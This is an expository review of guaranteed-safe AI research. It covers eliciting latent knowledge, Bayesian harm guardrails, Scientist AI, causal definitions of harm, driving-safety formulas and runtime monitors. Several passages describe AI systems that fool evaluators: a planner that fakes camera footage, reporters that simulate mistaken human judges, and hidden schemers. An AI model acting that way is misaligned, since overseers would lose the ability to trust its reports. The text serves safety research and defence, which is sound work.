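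Built-in constraints can also rule out events that can happen. Chen and Zhu recommend that medical world models follow clinical rules instead of mechanical ones, and they count a simulated tumour that shrinks without treatment as a hallucination, although real tumours very occasionally do this. A simulator that forbids it may be more accurate on average, but it violates the position paper's requirement that a model should, where feasible, allow everything that can happen.

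### The diamond in the vault

Even a model with the right physical variables needs a translation into human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why training one, the obvious approach, may fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake.

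To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So the owners add a "reporter", another network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. When people judge every training scene correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so they score equally well. If the footage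 makes people wrongly believe that the diamond is safe, the simulator reports that it is safe. When the training labels contain such mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear reason why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides a result of the second kind. It represents the world, the trained system and the evaluator who gives feedback in a single causal diagram, and proves two theorems. The first is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. The second is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training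 may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method has no way to favor one capable system over another.

The second theorem is stated with "may", so success remains possible but not certain. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Researchers who can examine the network's internals might be able to tell a translator from a simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work that used no labels to find directions in language models' internal activity that track truth. The paper's own method instead trains a model under many grades of oversight, tells the model which grade applies, and then at deployment asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would want. Presumably no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the method relies on extrapolation, where Friedl and colleagues found the risk.

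The theorems understate the difficulty in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave ontology mismatch, where the variables differ, for later work. They ask what it would mean to honestly answer a question about something that has no counterpart in one's model.

### The most cautious plausible theory

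Another response is to accept that the data allow several interpretations and act on the most worrying of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this idea to derive a bound on the probability of harm. They give each candidate theory of the world a prior probability, update it on the data by Bayes's rule, and use the theory to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the risk above a threshold. They compare this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom is right although nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that person, so the committee follows its most pessimistic member, whose estimate of the danger can't be too low.

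Suppose the robot uses its knee-high beam, and three theories about ladders each had a prior probability of one third. Spot checks by staff have since changed those probabilities.

| Theory | Probability now | Chance of hitting someone on entering |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses ladders in the aisle | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| Workers use them now and then | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Workers use them every day | 0.02 | 0.05 |

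The average risk is about 0.0012. For a given number α, the cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. With α = 0.05, the rule drops the last theory, and the highest remaining risk is 0.001. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three, and the highest risk is 0.05.

The owners can use the theorem to work out which α they can justify. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the chance of failure they will tolerate. If α is below δ·p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the theories that the rule keeps. With p = 1/3 and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.017. The owners therefore can't justify α = 0.05, and the robot has to stay out.

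When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's probability does not rise on average as data accumulate. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ·p, which is enough to keep it on the list. The highest risk on a list that includes the true theory can't be lower than the true risk.

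The robot's original bound also assumed the worst case, but over fixed ranges for q and e, whereas here the data help determine which possibilities remain. If no data distinguish the three ladder theories, each keeps a probability of one third and the robot never enters, which is safe but inconvenient.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated machine with ten levers. A hidden pattern of ten binary digits determined the average reward from each lever, so there were 1,024 theories, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting. When α was small, the guardrail rejected almost every pull and the agent survived but earned little, while an α near 1 led to few rejections and frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories,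 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, so the theorem applies only when the guardrail is very cautious. Limiting this overcaution is one of the paper's open problems.

Two of the bound's assumptions affect whether it ties the safety specification to physical reality. The true theory must be on the list with a probability above zero, and each theory must define harm. If all three ladder theories counted only collisions with people standing on the floor, each would put the risk at about 0.0001. The bound would then be correct for those collisions but would not cover the risk to a worker on a ladder.

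Bengio and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. One theory defines H = 1 as "harm occurred", another defines it as "somebody recorded that harm occurred", and the two otherwise agree. While the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory, so their relative probability does not change. If the recording fails, the data will tend to favour the wrong theory. This is a Bayesian form of the human simulator problem, but the cautious rule offers some protection. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain on the list until the first failure. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt to tamper.

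The same approach would help with the small network. If the owners kept both c = 0 and c = 2 and treated an aisle as occupied whenever either value implied that it was, the robot would wait for the worker on the ladder. A person or a search procedure would still have to include c = 0 among the candidates.

### Statements as latent variables

Nobody can list candidate theories of the whole world by hand. In 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probabilities with a neural network and have no goals of its own. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero has since developed the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gives a non-technical overview, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal treatment.

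The July design gives every meaningful statement in ordinary language its own true-or-false variable. Its central network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In the Predictor's training data, measurements and proved theorems count as facts, and almost everything else is recorded as a claim that somebody made. For example, the data would contain "someone wrote in the shift log that aisle 4 was clear at noon" rather than "aisle 4 was clear at noon". The existence of the log entry is certain, but whether the aisle was clear becomes a latent variable. The training procedure must include that variable among the possible explanations of the entry, perhaps alongside "the writer checked only at floor level".

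This directly addresses the human simulator. The owners can ask what a log would record or whether a person was in the aisle, and the two questions use different words and variables. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the programme, Bengio says that the system should generalise to properties it has never observed because they are expressed in the same language as those it has observed.

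The Predictor also serves as the guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates how likely harm is if it releases that figure, and compares this with the likelihood if it withholds it. If releasing the figure has a 30% chance of leading to harm, the system returns no prediction.

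The main theorem in the July paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because the training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause.

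The theorem is about hidden goals and mostly assumes binding. Like the 2024 paper, it requires at least one candidate model of the world to be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the candidates include programs of any length, so they should cover every known scientific model. They also assume that factual wording keeps its meaning where the training data contain few direct facts, which they say experiments must confirm. The paper specifies what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. Safety is relative to what the data support, which may differ from the truth.

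Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, since the network may hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. They reply that a hidden schemer would still have to keep up a consistent pattern of false answers, which should be rare. That is a reasonable reply about schemers, but their paper explicitly excludes harm from isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a robot can hit a worker on a ladder after a single such mistake. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, mentions critics' more general worries that the design would be less solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter.

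Some statements have no settled truth value for the Predictor to estimate. The sorting step would turn "torture is wrong" into a record that a particular person said so, which everyone can accept as a fact whatever they think about ethics. Bengio and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false. "Part of a person is between the racks" comes close to meeting that condition, but "the robot harmed a worker" may not if the robot only made the worker jump.

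## Terms for harm, law and other social facts

Before the warehouse's owners can forbid the robot to harm anyone, they have to decide whether making a worker jump counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, in an appendix, a way to settle such cases. The appendix condenses a definition of harm from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and Halpern co-authored both papers.

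### A definition with a default

The definition needs a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for the person concerned. A function u gives every outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A number d, the default utility, represents how well the person could normally expect to fare. An action that led to outcome o harmed the person if two conditions hold:

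1. u(o) < d.
2. For some alternative action and some better outcome o′, choosing the actual action over the alternative caused o rather than o′.

Suppose a worker's utility is 1 if undisturbed, 0.9 if startled and 0.2 if hit by the robot. The robot enters the aisle and startles the worker. If it had waited, the worker would have been undisturbed, so condition 2 holds. If workers are entitled to a shift without frights, the default d is 1, and the robot has harmed the worker because 0.9 is below 1. If people in warehouses should expect an occasional surprise, d might be 0.85, and the robot has harmed nobody, even though the robot, the worker and every equation are the same.

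The default also affects how much harm an action does. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern take the lower of the default and the better outcome's utility, then subtract the utility of what happened. Hitting the worker then does 0.8 units of harm if the default d is 1, and 0.65 if d is 0.85.

Beckers and colleagues include a default because otherwise every failure to do someone a favour would count as harm. A diner who leaves no tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they consider this flexibility an advantage because it helps people see what they disagree about. It would help a court, which can hear both sides and choose a default for each case, but a verifier needs the default beforehand for every situation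 the model allows.

Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) instead compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default action. Both accounts require somebody to supply a norm.

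Somebody also has to list the available actions. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the modeler adds that option and assumes Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle whether to add the option or whether Bob is right.

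Dalrymple proposed limiting how much harm an AI controller adds compared with doing nothing. Bob would have been hurt either way, so his injury doesn't count as added harm, which seems reasonable. But Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Those deaths don't count either, although most people would say the drone harmed the refugees. If "harmed" is simply true or false, a controller could also turn what would have been a broken finger into a death without adding any harm under this limit.

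Dalrymple and colleagues call the causal definition "just a starting point" and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge. One difficulty is that deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues rely on models with few enough variables for a computer to check every possibility, and a world model of a city's traffic would be far too large for that. The definition also does not complete the binding, because u, d and the list of actions each need their own designation.

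### Vagueness, open texture and institutions

Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is a vague predicate because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. A robot that passes five metres away frightens nobody and one that passes five centimetres away frightens almost everyone, but there is no exact distance at which a robot becomes frightening.

A safety proof can tolerate this kind of vagueness, because safe binding allows any number of false alarms. The owners can pick a distance at which nobody would claim to have been harmed, perhaps two metres, and treat everything closer as unsafe. Bengio and colleagues treat ambiguous wording similarly in Scientist AI. If a safety question has several readings and the evidence supports a dangerous one, that reading should add to the estimated risk. The approach fails when neither acting nor refusing to act is clearly safe, as at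 Warsaw.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different problem in 1945, which he called open texture. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It is unclear whether this is an extraordinary cat or something else, even though nobody had thought of "cat" as a doubtful word. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that people can't foresee every situation in which a term might apply, so no set of rules can settle its use in all of them. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), some possible cases have no right answer however tightly people define the term.

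The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised the same difficulty for statutes in 1958. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car but may or may not apply to roller skates or a toy car. Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A working military truck put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is undoubtedly a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to keep it out.

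Inside a formal model no term has open texture, because w is always 0 or 1. The open texture is instead in the relation ρ, which translates real states into model states. Suppose the owners designate "occupied" as "any part of a person is between the racks". A worker in an office then steers a humanoid machine through the aisle. The worker's gloves press on the hands whenever the machine touches something, so if the robot hits the machine, the collision may hurt the worker's wrist. The designation doesn't settle whether part of that worker was between the racks.

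*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction affects how the owners can settle their questions. They can measure whether the gloves transmit a dangerous force. But if the remaining question is whether the machine's hand counts as part of a person, no measurement will answer it and they have to choose.

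Engineers could fall back on the broad rule that the aisle is occupied if it contains anything except racks, stock and air. This rule works because they can list what belongs in an aisle, and it covers the humanoid machine even though nobody had it in mind. "Harm" is harder to treat this way, because a list of certainly harmless outcomes would have to include enough for the robot to do its job and still be short enough for people to audit.

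Some facts exist only because people accept them. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle called these institutional facts and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as money in a country that accepts it. Suppose two aisles are physically identical, but a supervisor has declared one of them closed. To capture the difference, a physical description would have to include the supervisor, everyone who accepts the supervisor's authority, and what they would do if someone ignored it.

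In one respect, though, institutional facts are easier to bind than physical ones. People create them by declaration, so they can agree to let a record determine them. If, under the warehouse's rules, an aisle is closed exactly when the shift system lists it as closed, the robot can read the answer from the system. Jackson's stock records can't work this way, because recording a number doesn't change how many widgets are on the shelves. The advantage disappears if the owners use "closed" as a substitute for "empty", since a closed aisle can still have a worker in it.

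### Whether every specification is incomplete

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the problem is insoluble for any ambiguous concept outside the system. Young represents the truth about whether something is harmful as a random variable O, and the AI system's specification as another variable, I. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about O before learning anything. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever H(O) is above zero,

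I(O; I) < H(O)

so the specification always misses something, however good the learning algorithm and however plentiful the data.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality and the "externality" of O. The data processing inequality is a standard result that processing data can't add information about its source. By itself it shows only that I(O; I) is *at most* H(O). If O is the toss of a fair coin and a camera records every toss correctly, the coin is outside the camera, but the recording still carries one bit about the toss, which is all of its entropy. The strict inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), holds exactly when some uncertainty about O remains after someone has read the specification. That is plausible for harm, but it is also what the theorem is supposed to establish, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of externality.

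The argument also assumes that O has a definite value in every case. If Waismann is right, some questions about harm have no right answer, so in those cases there is no information about O for a specification to leave out.

Even if every specification is incomplete, a specification may still be safe. Young proposes measuring alignment quality by the share of H(O) that a filter captures. For example, two filters could be compared on this measure when half of the actions an AI system proposes are harmful.

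| Filter | Harmful actions it passes | Harmless actions it blocks | Share of H(O) captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | Half | 31% |
| Accurate | 1 in 100 | None | 96% |

The cautious filter has the lower score but never labels a harmful action safe. The accurate filter lets some harmful actions through, and a planner that searches for gaps may find them. Safe binding requires that every action the specification permits is actually safe, but the specification need not distinguish harmful from harmless actions among those it forbids.

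*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the case more precisely. It proves a lower bound on how much information an agent's reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, must carry about the true one to be safe to pursue. Under some conditions the amount is prohibitive. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing that it is bad to hit a worker in aisle 3 gives no information about aisle 4. Human judgements of harm are much more regular, and a few general rules can cover many cases. A safety specification also differs from a goal because the robot can often satisfy it by waiting.

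Young proposes limiting an AI system physically, with hardware that bounds its speed, force and reach whatever its software does. A robot that can't push hard enough to break a bone needs a less exact definition of harm. This is a sensible precaution for warehouse machines but is of little use for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

### A distance in place of a legal duty

The best argument for tying a social term to physical reality is that engineers have already replaced one with a formula. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, propose a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could hurt others. Courts gradually clarify what "reasonable care"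 means.

No self-driving car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim to guarantee that the car never *causes* one. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind." In place of a judgement about whether a driver is dangerously close, they calculate a minimum gap:

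d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, and the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_r.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is

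30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres

A situation is "dangerous" when the gap is smaller than the minimum safe distance, and the rear car must respond by braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does so never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the rules for following another car.

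The term "dangerous" is now easy to tie to physical measurements, since cars can measure distance and speed, but deciding what is "reasonable" is now part of choosing the parameters. The minimum gap of 102.75 metres assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the minimum gap is 114 metres, and a car that keeps only 102.75 metres may crash. In the worst case, the rear car still needs 11.25 metres to stop when it reaches the front car, and hits it at about 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h). The proof remains valid, and whether the driver or manufacturer took reasonable care depends on whether 8 m/s² was a reasonable assumption.

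A larger figure for b_f covers more real cars but makes the rules less practical. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 159 metres. Even 102.75 metres is more than three seconds of driving, compared with 60 metres under the familiar two-second rule. Other drivers would probably keep cutting into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values.

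IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, set out to specify such assumptions in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. In slides about the final draft, IEEE (2022) lists which properties of other road users a safety model must consider in each of several traffic situations. When a car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must include an assumed maximum for how hard that vehicle will brake. The slides give this maximum as a symbol, without a number. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the draft defines as technically possible and having a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition replaces the legal word "reasonable" with "credible", but somebody still has to decide which rates are credible.

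Other documents supply some of the missing numbers. According to the slides, a German regulation lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². This was one of only two assumptions of this kind that the working group found in regulations. A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find suitable values for a given situation. IEEE also states that standard 2846 doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

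Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) show in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* how hard the numbers are to choose. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but owners can fit better tyres or brakes. The rear car's braking also varies with worn parts, wet brakes and the slope of the road. A value of b_r low enough for an icy hill would make the car intolerably slow on dry, level ground, so the paper suggests dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own limits.

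Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens during braking, because it compares only where the two cars end up afterwards. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 3 metres before it responds and by another 4.5 metres before its speed falls to that of the front car, so it needs at least 7.5 metres. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, which excludes this case. Because the rule was written as a formula, they could find the problem and propose a correction more precise than any that could be made to "reasonable care".

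Stipulation is useful because it turns an argument about careful driving into a much narrower one about measurable quantities. But the formula is only one interpretation of the law, and a court may decide that a car that obeyed it was still careless. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Two countries could correctly use different numbers in the same formula.

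In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues try to learn from driving data how road users share responsibility for avoiding a collision. Cars using this approach could drive less cautiously than those that rely on worst-case assumptions. But data on how people drive don't establish how they ought to drive, which is what a judge considers when assessing reasonable care. If most drivers in a city follow too closely, a system that learns from them may treat that distance as meeting their share of the responsibility.

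### People who might do anything

The safe-gap formula's only assumption about the other driver is a limit on braking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to human behaviour in general. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, so they would instead use nondeterminism, listing a set of possible behaviours for each person.

This is sound if the set includes everything people might do. The modeller doesn't need to understand anyone's motives or estimate any probabilities. But people can do a great deal, so the set has to be large. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, which takes a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², needs 3.5 seconds to stop. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1.8 metres per second can cover 6.3 metres in that time. The literature that IEEE reviewed also includes a running speed of 12.4 metres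 per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. At that speed, a pedestrian could cover 43 metres before the car stopped, and a car that allowed for this could hardly drive down a street with people on it.

Modellers can get a useful proof by leaving the sprinters out, but they then have to justify the omission. The problem is worse when an AI system affects people through what it tells them. If the model allows readers to respond to advice in any physically possible way, a reader could respond to a bread recipe by setting fire to the kitchen, and no advice could be proved safe. Excluding that reader requires a judgement about how reasonable people behave, which nondeterminism was supposed to avoid.

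Nondeterminism also represents only what people might do. A model can include the startled worker jumping, freezing or running, but whether any of these counts as harm still depends on the utilities and the default.

### Wise judges and who appoints them

Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining harm by how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. This definition has the right form for a designation. It can handle the memorial truck and the remote-controlled machine, because judges can consider a rule's purpose and decide new cases as they come up. It is also close to Safe_real, the fully informed judgement that safe binding already relies on.

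However, it defines the right answer without giving the verifier a way to compute it. Verification requires an answer for every state in the world model, and the judges are hypothetical, so engineers would have to train a model of them. That model would face the same difficulties as other learned predicates, including human simulators and Goodhart's law.

A panel of real judges is more useful for testing a formal predicate. The owners could show it 3,000 randomly chosen situations that the predicate calls safe. If the panel agreed every time, they could be 95% confident that it would disagree with the predicate on fewer than one in 1,000 such situations. This is evidence about the false-safe error rate, at least for situations like those in the sample. Where the panel is split, the owners can treat the situation as unsafe. Young suggests large studies of how much people disagree about cases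 such as medical triage. These would show how often panels would split.

The owners still have to decide who sits on the panel. Under the position paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI, collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable. Ammann makes this a research aim in the 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme that Dalrymple started. She wants methods that help people express their goals, including knowledge they find hard to put into words, and help diverse groups deliberate over safety specifications. She is interested in "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where preferences conflict. The resulting specifications should be close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

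A small example shows what such a bargain can and can't settle. Suppose workers and owners have to agree how close a warehouse robot may come to a person. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that party would get if the talks failed. If these talks fail, the warehouse will either use no robots, worth 3 to the workers and 1 to the owners, or run them without limits, worth 0 to the workers and 6 to the owners.

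| Minimum distance | Value to workers | Value to owners | Product of gains if failure means no robots | Product of gains if failure means no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10 | 4 | 7 × 3 = 21 | Owners refuse |
| 1 m | 8 | 7 | 5 × 6 = **30** | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 10 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4 × 4 = **16** |

The bargain gives a minimum distance of 1 metre if the workers can keep the robots out and half a metre if they can't, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both cases. The fallback plays the same role here as the default utility in the definition of harm. The parties can't set it by bargaining, because they need it before they start. In a real warehouse, it would probably come from employment law or from whichever side had more power.

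## Checking the tie while the system runs

Suppose the workers and owners agree on a minimum distance of 1 metre. A proof that the robot keeps to it will depend on assumptions about how well the wheels grip, how fast people move and what the sensor can detect, and nobody can prove all of these in advance. That may not be necessary if the robot compares its model with its sensor readings while it works, and switches to a safe action as soon as the two don't match. The owners would then only need to find out in time when the model is wrong, which may be much easier than making sure it is always right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it during operation.

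### A monitor derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a safety proof into a program that makes this comparison. Its running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres, and the current level is x. A controller measures the level, sets the net flow f into the tank, and acts again within T seconds. The pipes carry at most 1 litre per second in either direction.

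They start by proving that a model of the tank is safe. The model is hybrid, meaning that it combines separate decisions with continuous motion. At each decision the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

and the level then changes at the rate f until the next decision. Even the largest permitted flow can't push the level past m in T seconds. It follows that a level that starts between 0 and m stays there however often the cycle repeats.

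The real tank may have a different controller, such as a neural network, and its valves may stick. The monitor therefore has to take two consecutive sets of readings and check whether any run of the model leads from one to the other. That is too hard to work out from scratch every few seconds, so a theorem prover simplifies the question beforehand. It removes whatever holds in every case and leaves some arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. If f⁺ is the new flow, x⁺ the new level and t⁺ the time since the last decision, the condition is

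−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 99 litres and T is 2 seconds, so the largest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands a flow of 0.8, a *controller monitor* rejects the command before it reaches the valves and substitutes a fallback action that has been proved safe, such as closing the inlet. If the controller commands 0.4, the command goes through, and the level should be 99.8 litres 2 seconds later. If the sensor reads 99.95 instead, the *model monitor* check fails because no run of the model produces that reading, and the fallback takes over.

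A monitor that checked only for an overflow would react too late, and the model monitor can too, because it compares readings after the water has moved. A *prediction monitor* therefore checks each command in advance, allowing for a limited error in the physics. If the real flow can differ from the commanded flow by up to 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 100.2, so the monitor rejects it. A command of 0.4 can't bring the level above 100.

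By the main theorem, the level is safe at every reading if the run starts in the safe range and every consecutive pair of readings passes the model monitor. This holds because each passing pair is a possible step of the model, the steps join into one run, and the original proof covers every run of the model. A further theorem covers the time between readings. If the prediction monitor passes, no disturbance within the stated limit can make the level unsafe before the next check.

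The theorems depend on several assumptions. Sensors must supply every variable that the model changes. The model can include a margin for sensor error, and without one the monitor would constantly raise false alarms. Checks must come at most T seconds apart, and the real physics must stay within the stated distance of the model. Mitsch and Platzer write that if the deviation has no limit, no controller can guarantee safety between readings. The fallback must also work. For example, the system can't fall back on closing the inlet if the inlet valve is stuck.

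Mitsch and Platzer used ModelPlex to generate monitors for existing models of cruise control, trains and ground robots, whose safety proofs took up to 3,350 steps. Engineers had used an older scheme, Simplex, to switch from an unverified controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from Simplex because its monitors come with proofs of correctness and check the surroundings as well as the controller.

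This approach suits guaranteed-safe AI because nobody has to understand the controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives that any controller for a simple car with position p is safe if it does not alter p directly and picks a velocity v with p + T·v > 0. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses similar monitors to restrict the actions of learning agents. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) compute safe corrections during operation and report little extra computing time in a test on adaptive cruise control. For robots that plan with large general-purpose models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes monitors that also check parts of the system's symbolic world model, with a simple verified controller as a backup.

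### Widening a model until it fits the record

The tolerance of 0.1 litres per second must be large enough that the real tank stays within it, but small enough that the monitor doesn't reject nearly everything. Reachset conformance offers a way to choose the tolerance from data. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every moment, the outputs it allows include every output the real system can produce.

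Suppose a model predicts that a robot moving at 2 metres per second takes 0.50 metres to stop, but 200 recorded stops range from 0.46 to 0.57 metres. The engineers add an uncertain term to the model, between −0.04 and +0.07 metres, so that the model allows all 200 stops. If they then prove that the robot never hits a wall 0.6 metres away, the proof covers every stopping distance from 0.46 to 0.57 metres.

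Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the idea to a car's brake system on a test bench. When a supplier changes a part, engineers can widen the model's uncertainty immediately and tighten it again after new measurements. They also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, so for a system with five parts and four versions of each, engineers would need to study 20 part versions instead of 1,024 complete systems.

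The 200 stops don't prove anything about the next one, which may happen on spilled oil and take 0.9 metres. The definition covers everything the robot *can* do, but the data show only what it has done. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, accept that finite data can't certify conformance and instead bound the chance that a new case falls outside the model. On average, a model fitted to n recordings covers at least

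1 − d/(n + 1)

of new cases, where d is the number of quantities that the fit adjusts. For the stops, d is 2, one for each end of the range, so the bound is 1 − 2/201, or about 99%. The reasoning is simple in this case. If all 201 stops happen under the same conditions, the newest is as likely as any other to be the longest or the shortest.

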